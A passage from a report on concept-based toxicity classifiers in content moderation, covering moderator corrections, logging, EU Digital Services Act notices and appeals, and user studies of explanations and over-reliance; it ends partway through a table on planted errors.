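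The system should also consider how long each answer takes, since a moderator can check for profanity at a glance but may have to open the whole thread to judge a quotation. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes a system that weighs the expected gain in accuracy against the effort of asking. A platform could also skip questions on easy posts and ask several on hard ones, which *A Closer Look* describes as sharing one budget across a batch of cases.

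Some questions are poor even if the answer would matter, because a person may do no better than the classifier when the evidence is missing. For one photograph, Pugnana and colleagues' system had a person check five of the 112 concepts, including the colour of the bird's underparts, which grass partly covered.

### Simulated and human corrections

Published gains from correcting concepts mostly come from images and from simulations in which every correction is right. Singhi and colleagues' results give a rough gain per correction:

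| Photographs | Realignment | Corrections per image | Accuracy | Average gain per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | No | 13 | about 68% to 90% | 1.7 points |
| Birds | No | about 24 | about 68% to 93.9% | 1.1 points |
| Birds | Yes | about 16 | about 68% to 93.9% | 1.6 points |
| Animals | No | 19 | about 90% to 98% | 0.4 points |
| Animals | Yes | 12 | about 90% to 98% | 0.7 points |

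*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports much larger gains of 12.2 to 13.8 points from a single correction. The tests covered only images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, and each correction added the concept most typical of the right class. Choosing that concept requires already knowing the right class, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. The clearest gain on medical images is still from the x-ray experiment by Koh and colleagues, who also simulated the corrections.

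Real people do worse, as Bogani and colleagues found in experiments with 705 participants. Each participant classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two species of sparrow. The model showed six concepts per item, and 173 participants could change them. About a third of those 173 never did. The others didn't catch everything either, and they changed some values that were already right:

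| Items | Wrong values changed | Right values changed | Accuracy on items with an edit | Accuracy on items without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds | 33% | 5% | 88% | 79% |

At these rates, people's edits can make a fairly accurate model's concept values worse overall. For the emails, the edits would fix more values than they broke only if more than 29% of the values were wrong to begin with. For the birds, the threshold is 13%. The email figures may exaggerate the damage, because language models produced the "right" values and some of the edits may have been reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the same emails, they initially agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

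The emails are a closer comparison for toxicity moderation than the bird photographs, since they are text and their concepts, such as time pressure, require interpretation. The difference in accuracy on bird photographs doesn't prove that editing helped, because participants chose which items to edit and may have chosen the ones they understood best. Professional moderators with a written policy and regular practice might do better than these online volunteers.

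Furby and colleagues found that clinicians' edits generally made the model's concept values more accurate but didn't improve its diagnoses. They suggest that the model and the clinicians weighted the concepts differently, which is the wrong-weight problem again. In blackjack, players' edits helped or did no harm when the model was inaccurate, but made its decisions worse when it was already nearly perfect. Only seven clinicians and 23 players edited anything, so these results are tentative.

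Two further experiments tested bird classifiers using people's recorded uncertainty. Collins and colleagues found that some human answers corrected a wrong classification, while others made a right one wrong. Pugnana and colleagues generated fallible answers from annotators' uncertainty and found that a system that could ask about both concepts and the final decision did no better than one that could ask only about the final decision. This makes overrides look more useful than corrections, but the experiment assumed that people always got the final decision right. A moderator who is unsure whether a comment breaks the rules may still be able to tell that it contains a quotation.

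### What to log

Because moderators make mistakes, the log has to contain enough detail for someone to judge a correction later, and certainly before anyone reuses it on other posts. For the quoted message, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Quotation |
| Old value and new value | 0.1, 1 |
| Changed by | Moderator 17 |
| Reason | "Writer reproduces a message sent to them" |
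| Score before and after | 0.83, 0.34 |
| Decision override | None |
| Shown but not answered | Insult, threat, identity attack, profanity |
| Context shown | Post only |
| Policy version | 4.2 |
| Classifier version | 11 |
| Time taken | 14 seconds |

The old value shows whether the classifier was unsure or confidently wrong. It is hard to interpret without the classifier version, because a retrained model may give the same post a different value. The policy version matters because a change in the rules can make an old answer wrong. If version 4.3 adds a rule that repeating abuse with approval doesn't count as quotation, a reviewer will need to recheck the "yes" answers given under version 4.2.

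Moderators should choose their reason from a short menu, with room for a note. Menu choices are quick to make and easy to count, while notes can reveal a missing concept. If 40 moderators override decisions in one month and write "song lyrics", the platform should consider adding that concept to its list. An override needs its own reason and its own field, so that nobody later mistakes "keep this post" for "this post contains no insult".

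The log should also distinguish a value that a moderator confirmed from one that nobody touched. A third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never changed a value, and most wrong values went uncorrected, so an untouched value is weak evidence of agreement. Changes made by realignment also need a separate label. If the log attributed them to the moderator, one click on "quotation" could look like three human judgments.

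The time a moderator spends on a correction helps to identify hurried answers, but a two-second correction isn't always careless, because the quotation marks may have been obvious. Time is more informative across many posts. If moderators take 30 seconds to judge whether a post is quoting someone and still disagree with each other, the interface probably isn't showing them enough of the thread.

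## Explaining the decision to the author of the post

When a platform removes a post, it sends the author a notice, and EU law specifies what the notice must contain. The author does not see the concept values or the log of a moderator's corrections.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act governs how online services in the EU handle illegal and rule-breaking content. Article 17, in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service restricts a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty covers removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments and suspending an account. The statement must give at least:

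- the type of restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether somebody reported the post
- any use of automated means to find the post or to decide on it
- the law or contract term that the post breaks, and why the post breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The statement must also be specific enough for the author to use those challenges effectively. The platform must provide it by the date the restriction begins, regardless of how it decided to impose the restriction. This seems to apply to a site that hides every post scoring above a threshold until a moderator has looked at it. The site would have to base its first notice on concept values that nobody has checked, so it should send a second notice if the moderator's reasons differ.

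Article 20 gives authors at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post have the same right if the platform leaves it up. The platform must answer with a reasoned decision, taken under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The platform can still use a language model to draft the answer, but it can't automate the whole process. Small firms are exempt from Article 20, though not from Article 17. Authors can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding, or to court.

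Appeals without human review can miss bullying, as in a recent case described in Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. A manipulated video ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta automatically closed a report about the video and the appeal that followed. Meta removed the video for bullying only after the Board got involved. The article doesn't say whether the case fell under EU law.

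The Digital Services Act also makes platforms publish figures on complaints, including how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of their automated tools' accuracy. A vague notice may discourage people from appealing, so a low number of reversals doesn't show that the reasons were good. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to check whether a platform gives specific facts or repeats one sentence for thousands of posts. The database is less useful for checking whether the reasons fit the posts, because platforms must leave out personal data, which may include words quoted from the post.

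Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies in fewer cases. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes it as a prohibition in principle on decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. *EU GDPR Article 22*, plainstamp's template for compliance notices, says that where the law allows such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

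Removing one comment probably doesn't affect its author significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an account that somebody earns a living from might. The decision isn't solely automated if a moderator properly examines the case. It's less clear whether that's still true if the moderator approves every recommended removal without reading the post. Separately, MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board called for more transparency and a fair appeals process in its first ruling on permanent bans.

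### Two notices for one comment

Take an invented comment on a large forum, in a thread about a town's housing shortage:

> Those people are rats. They've taken half our street and the council rolls out the red carpet for them.

The comment directly above it complains about refugees. The classifier gives the new comment a score of 0.91, and a moderator checks the concepts and removes it. If the platform kept only the score, its notice might read:

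> We removed your comment because our systems rated it toxic (0.91). Toxic comments break our community guidelines. If you disagree, you can appeal.

With the checked concepts, it could write:

> We have permanently removed your comment of 3 October in all countries. Rule 4.2 of our terms bans comparing people to animals because of their nationality, immigration status or another protected characteristic. You wrote "Those people are rats", and we understood "those people" to mean the refugees mentioned in the comment above yours. We saw no sign that you were rejecting the comparison. Nobody reported your comment. Our software flagged it and a moderator decided to remove it. You can appeal free of charge within six months and tell us which part you think we got wrong. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court.

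The table compares both notices with the list in Article 17. It leaves out the item on illegal content because the platform removed the comment under its own terms.

| Required information | Notice from the score | Notice from the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, place and duration | Removal only | Permanent removal in all countries |
| Facts and circumstances | A score | The quoted words, the group they refer to, and that nobody reported them |
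| Automated means | "Our systems", with no mention of the moderator | Software flagged the comment; a moderator decided |
| Rule and explanation | "Community guidelines" | Rule 4.2 and why it applies |
| Ways to challenge | An appeal | An appeal, a dispute settlement body or a court |

Part of this difference comes from better drafting. A platform with only a score could still add standard sentences about the duration, the moderator and the courts. But it couldn't fill in the facts or explain why the comment breaks a particular rule, because a score of 0.91 contains neither. Somebody would have to work out the reasons after the decision, and those reasons might not be the ones that led to it.

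### From concept values to reasons

Sending the author the concept values wouldn't be enough either. If the notice listed "attack on a group 0.90; dehumanising comparison 0.95", the author still wouldn't know which rule the comment broke, and might take 0.95 as a measure of how serious the offence was. "Artists are parasites" could also get 0.95 for dehumanising comparison without breaking rule 4.2.

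The notice has to connect each part of the rule to evidence:

| Part of rule 4.2 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A target | "Those people" |
| A protected characteristic | The comment above, which mentions refugees |
| A comparison to animals | "are rats" |
| The writer doesn't reject the comparison | No words of disagreement |

This also shows that the second row is the weakest part of the decision. The comment itself never mentions refugees, so that row depends entirely on how the moderator read the thread. A reader could not have seen this from two values of 0.90 and 0.95.

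A classifier that gives each concept one value for the whole post doesn't identify the words that support the reason for removal. The platform could use a slot-filling model like the one for PLEAD, or ask the moderator to mark them. Two moderators might mark different words, but the notice only needs words that fairly support the reason. If the abuse is implicit, as in "A brick is more effective", the platform would also have to quote the message that the post replies to and state what the reply implies.

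If the moderator overrode the classifier, the notice must use the moderator's reason. A template that always cites the concept with the highest value would give the author a false explanation whenever the real reason wasn't on the list of concepts.

Language models could turn checked concepts into readable notices. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) named better explanations to users as one possible benefit of Meta's March 2026 plans. They also warned of bias, hallucinations and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, also expects that language models may improve explanations.

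The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, asks for public comments on how to make LLM moderation more transparent to users, including in appeals. It also asks when systems should pass cases to people, how to prevent hallucinated output, and how to test and audit the models. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans a report with guidance for all companies. That access could make the report better informed than outside research, but readers may not be able to check all its claims about Meta.

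Until then, a platform can limit what the model is allowed to write. Article 17 requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision", so a persuasive paragraph that a model composes from the post alone may not comply. A safer approach is to give the model only the rule, the checked concepts and the marked words, and to have a program confirm that every quotation occurs in the post or the thread. The program would catch an invented quotation but not a misleading summary, so a moderator should read the notice in difficult cases.

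### Appealing against one concept

Suppose the author of the rats comment answers: "I meant the landlords who turned our street into holiday flats." This accepts that the comment compares people to rats and disputes only the protected characteristic. The appeal form could offer a question for each part of the rule:

- Did we misunderstand whom you meant?
- Did we misunderstand what you said about them?
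- Were you quoting someone or disagreeing with them?
- Is something else wrong with the decision?

The last question is necessary because Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, whether or not those grounds match a concept. For example, the author might argue that the rule is unclear or that the platform removed the wrong comment.

If the reviewer agrees that "those people" are landlords, rule 4.2 no longer applies, but the system should check the comment against the site's other rules before restoring it. If the comment had also threatened the landlords, the appeal could still fail even though the author was right that the comment wasn't about refugees. The reply to the author should explain this, and the platform should still correct its record that "those people" meant refugees.

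A person who reported a comment could contest a concept in the same way. If the platform had kept the rats comment on the grounds that its author was talking about landlords, a refugee who reported it could point to the comment above it.

The author's explanation can't settle the question by itself, because anyone could claim to have meant landlords. If the rule is based on how a reasonable reader would understand the post, the reviewer should check the thread for signs that readers would have taken it that way, such as an earlier comment about holiday flats that the author was answering. If the rule is based on what the author meant, the reviewer has to judge whether the author is telling the truth. The reasonable-reader rule is easier to apply consistently, but it will sometimes punish people for writing unclearly.

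The second reviewer should be someone other than the first moderator, although Article 20 doesn't say so explicitly. They need the comment, the whole thread and the version of the rule that was in force. At first, they shouldn't see the toxicity score, the concept values or the first moderator's answer, since any of these could lead them to repeat any mistake the first moderator made. The author's history of violations doesn't help identify "those people", so the platform should hide it unless it's relevant to the penalty.

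The reviewer could first answer the disputed question from the thread alone, then read the author's explanation and decide whether to change that answer. Only then would the system show the original decision and its log. The reviewer will still know from the appeal that somebody removed the comment, so a platform might occasionally mix in comments that nobody has appealed and check whether reviewers answer the same questions differently for those comments.

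A reviewer who looks only at the concept the author disputes may miss another mistake, especially if the author didn't understand the rule well enough to challenge the right part. The reviewer should therefore see the disputed concept first but still be able to correct the others.

### Explanations that help people avoid detection

Authors could also receive an explanation before they post. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) is a tool that shows a toxicity score from 0 to 100 and updates it as the author edits. Its classifier is BERT, an early language model, trained further on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity. RECAST underlines words more darkly the higher their attention weights in the model. These weights are an imperfect guide to what caused a score, but on 50 comments the words they picked out overlapped well with those the researchers had marked by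 hand.

RECAST also suggests alternatives for some words. It takes the 10 words closest in meaning and the 20 that BERT ranks as most likely in that position, then keeps those that have a low toxicity score themselves and lower the whole comment's score. The author can choose one, delete the word or write something else.

In the first of two studies, 50 people recruited online each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor, then four others with RECAST. Afterwards, 80% agreed that the tool helped them understand what the model labels as toxic, and 70% found it helpful for reducing toxicity. Several noticed that particular words affected the model's score more than meaning did. One found that an affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100%, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%.

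In the second study, 1,458 people rated the edited comments. The results differed sharply depending on whether the model or people judged them:

| Comments edited | Labelled toxic by the model | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Without RECAST | 9.9% | Generally less toxic |
| With RECAST | 2.4% | Generally more toxic |

People thought each kind of edit kept the original meaning about 60% of the time. RECAST helped its users satisfy the classifier, but other people found the resulting comments more toxic than those edited without help. RECAST's one advantage was that its users less often made a fairly mild comment worse. Participants always edited without the tool before using it, and they were paid to edit other people's comments, so authors defending their own words might behave differently.

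A tool like this could teach people to reword abuse until it passes. Wright and colleagues reply that people determined to evade a filter already do so by trial and error, for instance by changing the spelling of a banned hashtag. RECAST gives no help when it detects explicit hate speech, and they argue that people posting in good faith need to see a classifier's flaws before they can complain about them. This is a reasonable reply about deliberate evasion, but their experiment shows a second problem. Participants had no stake in the abuse, yet human judges still found their edits worse because they were working towards a score.

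The risk of helping authors evade the classifier is a stronger argument against a live score than against a notice of reasons. With a live score, the author of the rats comment could try "vermin", "parasites" and "an infestation" until one passed. The notice says that comparing people to animals because of their immigration status breaks rule 4.2, which is already in the forum's terms. A comment that used "vermin" instead of "rats" would break the same rule, even if the classifier missed it. A live display of concept values would have the same problem as a live score, since authors could adjust their wording until each value fell.

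Notices still reveal information that people can misuse. If authors learn that quotation can excuse a post, some will present their own abuse as a quotation from someone else. CyberWell warns that people already use humour and disclaimers to evade moderation. Vaguer notices would be a poor remedy because they would also leave honest authors unable to appeal. The Digital Services Act has no general exception for reasons that might help people avoid detection, though it requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible. A platform can explain the rule, the words at issue and how the moderator read them, while leaving out scores, thresholds and substitutes that would pass.

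## Testing whether moderators decide better

A notice to a post's author can only be as good as the moderator's decision behind it. On some platforms, people still make most of these decisions. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hate speech before moderators read it, cites X's 2024 figures, in which automated systems alone handled only 0.25% of the more than 2 million hate speech posts X removed.

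Several research teams have tested whether seeing reasons helps people judge the toxicity of posts faster or more accurately. None let participants change the reasons, so the results don't measure the effect of corrections. The experiments that let people edit concept values used emails, bird photographs, skin conditions and blackjack.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues ran their 2024 study with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from PLEAD, the dataset that marks which words fill each part of a rule. They saw 800 posts in each of three settings:

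- the post alone
- the post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke
- the post with a structured explanation, which highlighted the relevant words and named their role in the rule

For "immigrants are parasites", the general description would be a sentence from the policy about comparing people to insects, and the structured explanation would mark the words as PLEAD does.

Calabrese and colleagues used structured explanations produced by PLEAD's human annotators because they wanted to measure the effect of good explanations, and the best model available at the time had an F1 score of only 53%. They also planted some errors. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation in PLEAD, 10% broke the policy but had a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless but had an explanation that described a violation, though moderators saw no explanations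 in the first setting. For example, PLEAD's annotation of "Women like me are scum? Shut up" marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, and the team removed that mark. They edited the errors by hand to make them plausible, because obvious mistakes might have led moderators to ignore every explanation. They also told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation.

The moderators worked at very different speeds. Without explanations, the fastest averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45. The analysis therefore gave each moderator a separate baseline:

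time = this moderator's baseline + effect of the post's length + effect of the explanation + random variation

Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds. The standard error was 0.32, so the true saving probably lies between 0.7 and 2.0 seconds. Over 800 posts, which take about four hours, the average saving adds up to about 18 minutes. The general descriptions changed the average time by 0.02 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero.

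| Explanation | Moderators clearly faster | No clear change | Clearly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Structured | 9 | 13 | 3 |

All three moderators who were slower with structured explanations had started with them. About half of the 25 moderators said that the posts differed from their usual work, so the first batch probably took extra time in any setting. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order of the settings to spread this effect across them. Two of the nine moderators who started with structured explanations still worked faster with them.

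Accuracy didn't change significantly in either setting with explanations, even on the posts with planted errors. But the design could have missed some of the harm from wrong explanations, so this result doesn't show that professionals are immune to them. Nine in ten posts broke the policy, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have been 90% accurate. Without explanations, the best moderator scored 92% and the worst 73%. All the wrong explanations on abusive posts also still described a violation, so a moderator who believed one would have reached the right decision for the wrong reason.

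It's also unclear how many of the moderators' errors were really errors, because Calabrese and colleagues compared the moderators' decisions with crowdworkers' labels. A platform would normally treat its own moderators' decisions as the standard.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations. Fifteen said they had used them consistently, compared with two for the general descriptions. The moderators criticised the mistakes in the structured explanations and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted words. When asked what usually makes them unsure at work, they named slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Neither highlighting a slang word nor showing a concept value of 0.9 beside it would explain what the word means.

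### Highlighting intent for crowdworkers

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of highlighting on 100 Clickworker crowdworkers, who judged about 63 posts each. A model had marked words that expressed an intent, such as derogation or threat, or words that mentioned a social group. It had learned from examples that GPT-4o labelled, so the highlights contained a real system's mistakes. Other settings showed the classifier's confidence. Each aid also had a random version, to check that any benefit came from its content and not just from extra material on the screen.

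| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 | – |
| Intent highlighted | 79% | 33 | 3.81 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38 | 2.69 |
| Groups highlighted | 68% | 34 | 3.46 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 40 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 32 | 3.08 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 34 | 3.12 |

Intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, while random highlights didn't raise it. Group highlights hardly helped, presumably because a post can mention a group without attacking it. All the aids took time to use, and random highlights took the most, perhaps because people tried to make sense of them.

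Participants rated the highlights for usefulness and clearly preferred the real ones. They rated the confidence figures for how certain the model seemed, and gave real and random figures almost the same rating. This is a concern for toxicity scores, because a moderator who sees only a number may be unable to tell whether it is meaningful.

The paper reports that people with intent highlights outperformed the classifier by 12.9% in relative terms, or nine percentage points (79% versus 70%). This is notable because a meta-analysis cited in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

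Some of the gain may have come from people simply following the highlights. Few harmless posts should contain words marked "derogation", so the mark is almost enough to identify a post as harmful. Carvallo and colleagues also trained a classifier on posts with the intent marks added. Its F1 score on the same collection was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the same kind of model without the marks. The highlights therefore gave people useful information, but the experiment doesn't show how carefully they checked it.

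The study also kept only posts that at least four of five senior moderators had judged the same way. This excluded the posts that moderators dispute, where a concept display would be most useful.

### Spelling out what a post implies

Highlighting words can't explain why a post is abusive when the abuse is only implied. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) instead showed people a short text that named the targeted group and stated what the post implied about it. For a harmless post, the text explained why it was harmless, for example that it contained profanity but no prejudice.

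They assigned 454 Mechanical Turk workers to one of four groups. The groups saw no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one written by two of the researchers. Everyone judged the same 30 posts and chose between four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy. The other 20 were posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, half of them subtly toxic and half harmless but alarming. These are the percentages of correct answers:

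| Posts | No explanation | Target only | GPT-3.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 44.1 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Harmless but alarming | 56.0 | 57.7 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| Easy | 85.4 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| All | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 on harmless but alarming ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, so they made no difference overall. A platform that measured only how much abuse its moderators caught would have seen the improvement from GPT-3.5's explanations but missed the extra false alarms.

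People also took longer when they saw an explanation, with a median of about 15 seconds per post for any of the three kinds, compared with 10.6 seconds without one. Naming the target added about four seconds, although it took only a word or two to read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people shown the target spent the extra time thinking. These people didn't make better decisions, and 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. A concept interface that displayed "target: women" without showing what the post implies about women could have the same drawback.

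People's opinions of the explanations were a poor predictor of whether the explanations improved accuracy. Of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations, 77% agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who saw the expert explanations, but only the expert explanations improved overall accuracy.

### Wrong reasons that persuade

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's answer or reasoning when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need posts on which they know the system made a mistake, and a group of people who judge those posts without help:

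over-reliance = share of wrong decisions with the faulty explanation − share of wrong decisions without it

One post in Zhang and colleagues' study joked that a dating site and a family history site are the same website in Alabama, implying that people there marry their relatives. The experts explained this implication, but GPT-3.5 described the post as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Without an explanation, 55.4% of people judged the post correctly. With GPT-3.5's explanation, 39.8% did, so over-reliance on this post was 15.6 points.

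On another post, which denied a transgender person's gender, GPT-3.5 identified the implication and accuracy rose from 39.7% to 60.2%. Both explanations used the same format and confident tone, so a reader had few clues about which one to trust. GPT-3.5 was right on six of the ten subtly toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 was right on eight, and today's models would probably do better. Better models will mislead people less often, but moderators may check their explanations less carefully once mistakes become rare.

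In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) studied persuasion more directly. They had GPT-3 explain hateful and harmless tweets, then asked people to rate the explanations and how hateful the tweets were. According to Calabrese and colleagues' summary, wrong explanations could change people's minds about whether a post contained hate speech. They also point out that these people weren't professionals. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had found that non-professional annotators often change their judgments over time even without new information. An experiment that compares people's answers before and after an explanation therefore needs a second group that answers twice without seeing one.

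Over-reliance can look like success if researchers measure only agreement. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues gave 40 volunteers, 34 of them students, texts in English or German with a suggested label. The label came from a person, a classifier, a classifier whose labels a person had revised, or a classifier with a dashboard. The dashboard highlighted influential words, displayed the classifier's confidence and listed similar texts. German participants accepted 76% of the dashboard's labels, the highest rate of any German group. English participants accepted the revised labels most often, also at 76%.

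People can agree with a classifier's label when it is wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that they decided better. Geleta and colleagues nevertheless take the German result as evidence that the dashboard improved decisions. The German classifier was right about 68% of test texts when it only had to separate hate from everything else. If it was equally accurate in the experiment, people who accepted 76% of its labels must have accepted at least eight wrong labels out of every hundred they saw.

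### Showing what the score leaves out

Most explanations describe what led to the classifier's answer. Guo and colleagues argue that a person who already has that answer needs to know what it missed. They call such information *complementary signals*. Each signal is a yes/no property of a text, much like a concept, and its value depends on what the decision-maker already has:

value of a signal = accuracy of the best decisions from the recommendation and the signal − accuracy of the best decisions from the recommendation alone

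Suppose a classifier flags 100 comments, of which 70 break a rule and 30 only quote abuse. Someone who knows nothing else about them does best by removing them all, and is right 70 times. If a separate model reliably detects quotation, they can get all 100 right, so that signal can raise accuracy by 30 percentage points. Now suppose that 63 of the rule-breaking comments and 24 of the quotations contain a dehumanising comparison. Most comments with the comparison break a rule (63 of 87), and so do most without it (7 of 13), so removing them all is still the best choice. Knowing which comments contain the comparison therefore can't improve accuracy, even though the comparison might well have contributed most to the classifier's scores.

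Guo and colleagues trained a language model to report signals that are present in the text and improve on a recommended label. They then ran a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan published in advance. Each of 232 online participants judged the toxicity of 28 conversations between people and chatbots, seven under each of four conditions. Every condition included a recommended label, which came from one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority label from all annotators.

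| Added to the recommendation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Complementary signals | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| A prediction from a trained model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

In principle, the model's prediction contained the most information, but people did no better with it than with no help. They may not have trusted a bare prediction enough to follow it. Complementary signals raised accuracy by 11 points. This is the best evidence so far that short statements about a text can help people more than a model's verdict on it.

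The result may not carry over to a moderator with a written policy. Participants had to match a majority's opinion, and without the signals they did no better than guessing, so they had far more room to improve than professionals do. Still, the result is another reason for a concept interface to put quotation ahead of the concepts that raised the score most.

### Why speed and accuracy results differ

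Structured explanations saved the Snapchat moderators time but did not change their accuracy. Every kind of help slowed crowdworkers down, though some kinds improved their accuracy.

| Participants | Explanation | Accuracy | Time per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat moderators (Calabrese and colleagues) | Human-made highlights with planted errors | No clear change | 1.3 seconds less |
| Clickworker (Carvallo and colleagues) | Intent highlights from a model | 12 points higher | 6 seconds more |
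| Mechanical Turk (Zhang and colleagues) | Text by GPT-3.5 | No change | 4–5 seconds more |
| Mechanical Turk (Zhang and colleagues) | Text by experts | 4.7 points higher | 4–5 seconds more |

Part of the difference comes from who the participants were. Professionals already know the policy and can use highlights to find the relevant words quickly. Crowdworkers may also learn from the highlights what counts as abuse, which takes time but leads to better answers. Where professionals disagreed with PLEAD's labels, the labels may have been wrong.

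Practice probably matters too. The Snapchat moderators judged 800 posts in each setting, while the crowdworkers judged 30 or about 63 in total. The three Snapchat moderators who became slower had all used structured explanations in their first batch, so the crowdworkers may have stopped before they got used to the explanations. A longer experiment with crowdworkers would show whether the extra seconds disappear with practice.

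The quality of the explanations clearly affects accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the expert and GPT-3.5 explanations had the same format and took about equally long to read, but only the expert ones helped overall. The Snapchat result comes from human-made explanations, so a platform whose classifier gives worse reasons would probably save less time.

The choice of posts may matter most. None of Zhang and colleagues' explanations improved accuracy on easy posts. If one in ten posts in a review queue were hard, a 7.5-point gain on those posts would raise overall accuracy by only 0.75 points, while four extra seconds per post would slow the whole queue. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on hard posts, but a platform would first need a way to recognise them.

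### What the moderator is there to do

Platforms and lawmakers may expect more from human review than speed and accuracy. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list possible roles for a human in an automated process, and Verfassungsblog (2024), an academic blog about constitutional law, applies their list to moderation. The human might correct errors, supply reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility, or help users deal with the system. A human might also be there only to preserve a job, which the blog calls a very bad reason in moderation because the working conditions are so poor.

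All the experiments above test the first role, and some other roles can conflict with it. A moderator who correctly removes a post, but for the wrong reason, gives its author a false explanation. A moderator who approves nine in ten recommendations, each within two seconds, may be accurate if the classifier is, but can hardly take responsibility for the decisions.

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, September 2026) reviews research from several disciplines on how people and machines decide together in content moderation. It identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful, and finds that disciplines define "human in the loop" in considerably different ways. Mahlow offers the factors as a basis for evaluating existing and planned systems. Because there are so many factors, an experiment that changes only the explanation can't show that human review as a whole works.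 An editable interface might do well in a study but fail in a workplace where moderators have to meet a quota, lack training, or expect trouble for disagreeing with the classifier.

Mahlow adds that automated systems also need human expertise in their design, training and implementation. For a concept-based system, that includes defining the concepts.

### A trial with three arms

To find out whether editable concepts help, a platform could randomly assign moderators to one of three versions of the same interface:

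1. **Score only.** The moderator sees the post, its thread and the toxicity score.
2. **Concepts shown.** The moderator also sees the concept values but can't change them.
3. **Concepts editable.** The moderator can change the values, and the system recomputes the score.

Moderators in all three arms can keep or remove a post regardless of its score. Comparing the first two arms shows the effect of seeing the concepts, and comparing the last two shows the added effect of editing them. If a platform tested only the first and third, it couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the corrections or from having more information on the screen.

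Every moderator should first work through a batch with the score only. This would get them used to the posts and record their normal speed and accuracy, which matters when some people take seven times as long as others. After that, each moderator should stay in one arm, because someone who has spent a day correcting quotation values will probably keep looking for quotations when the screen shows only a score. The Snapchat study instead rotated its moderators through all the settings.

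The trial should use archived posts from the platform's own queue, so that planted errors can't cause the platform to wrongly remove or restore anything. It should include extra posts that are alarming but harmless. Before the trial, a panel of experienced moderators would decide what should happen to each post and which concepts apply, without seeing the classifier's output.

The planted errors need to go in both directions. The toy formula that gave the vermin comment 0.83 can produce three kinds:

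| Post | Planted error | Score with the correct value | Score shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vermin comment, which quotes abuse | Quotation 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.12 | 0.83 | Removing a harmless post |
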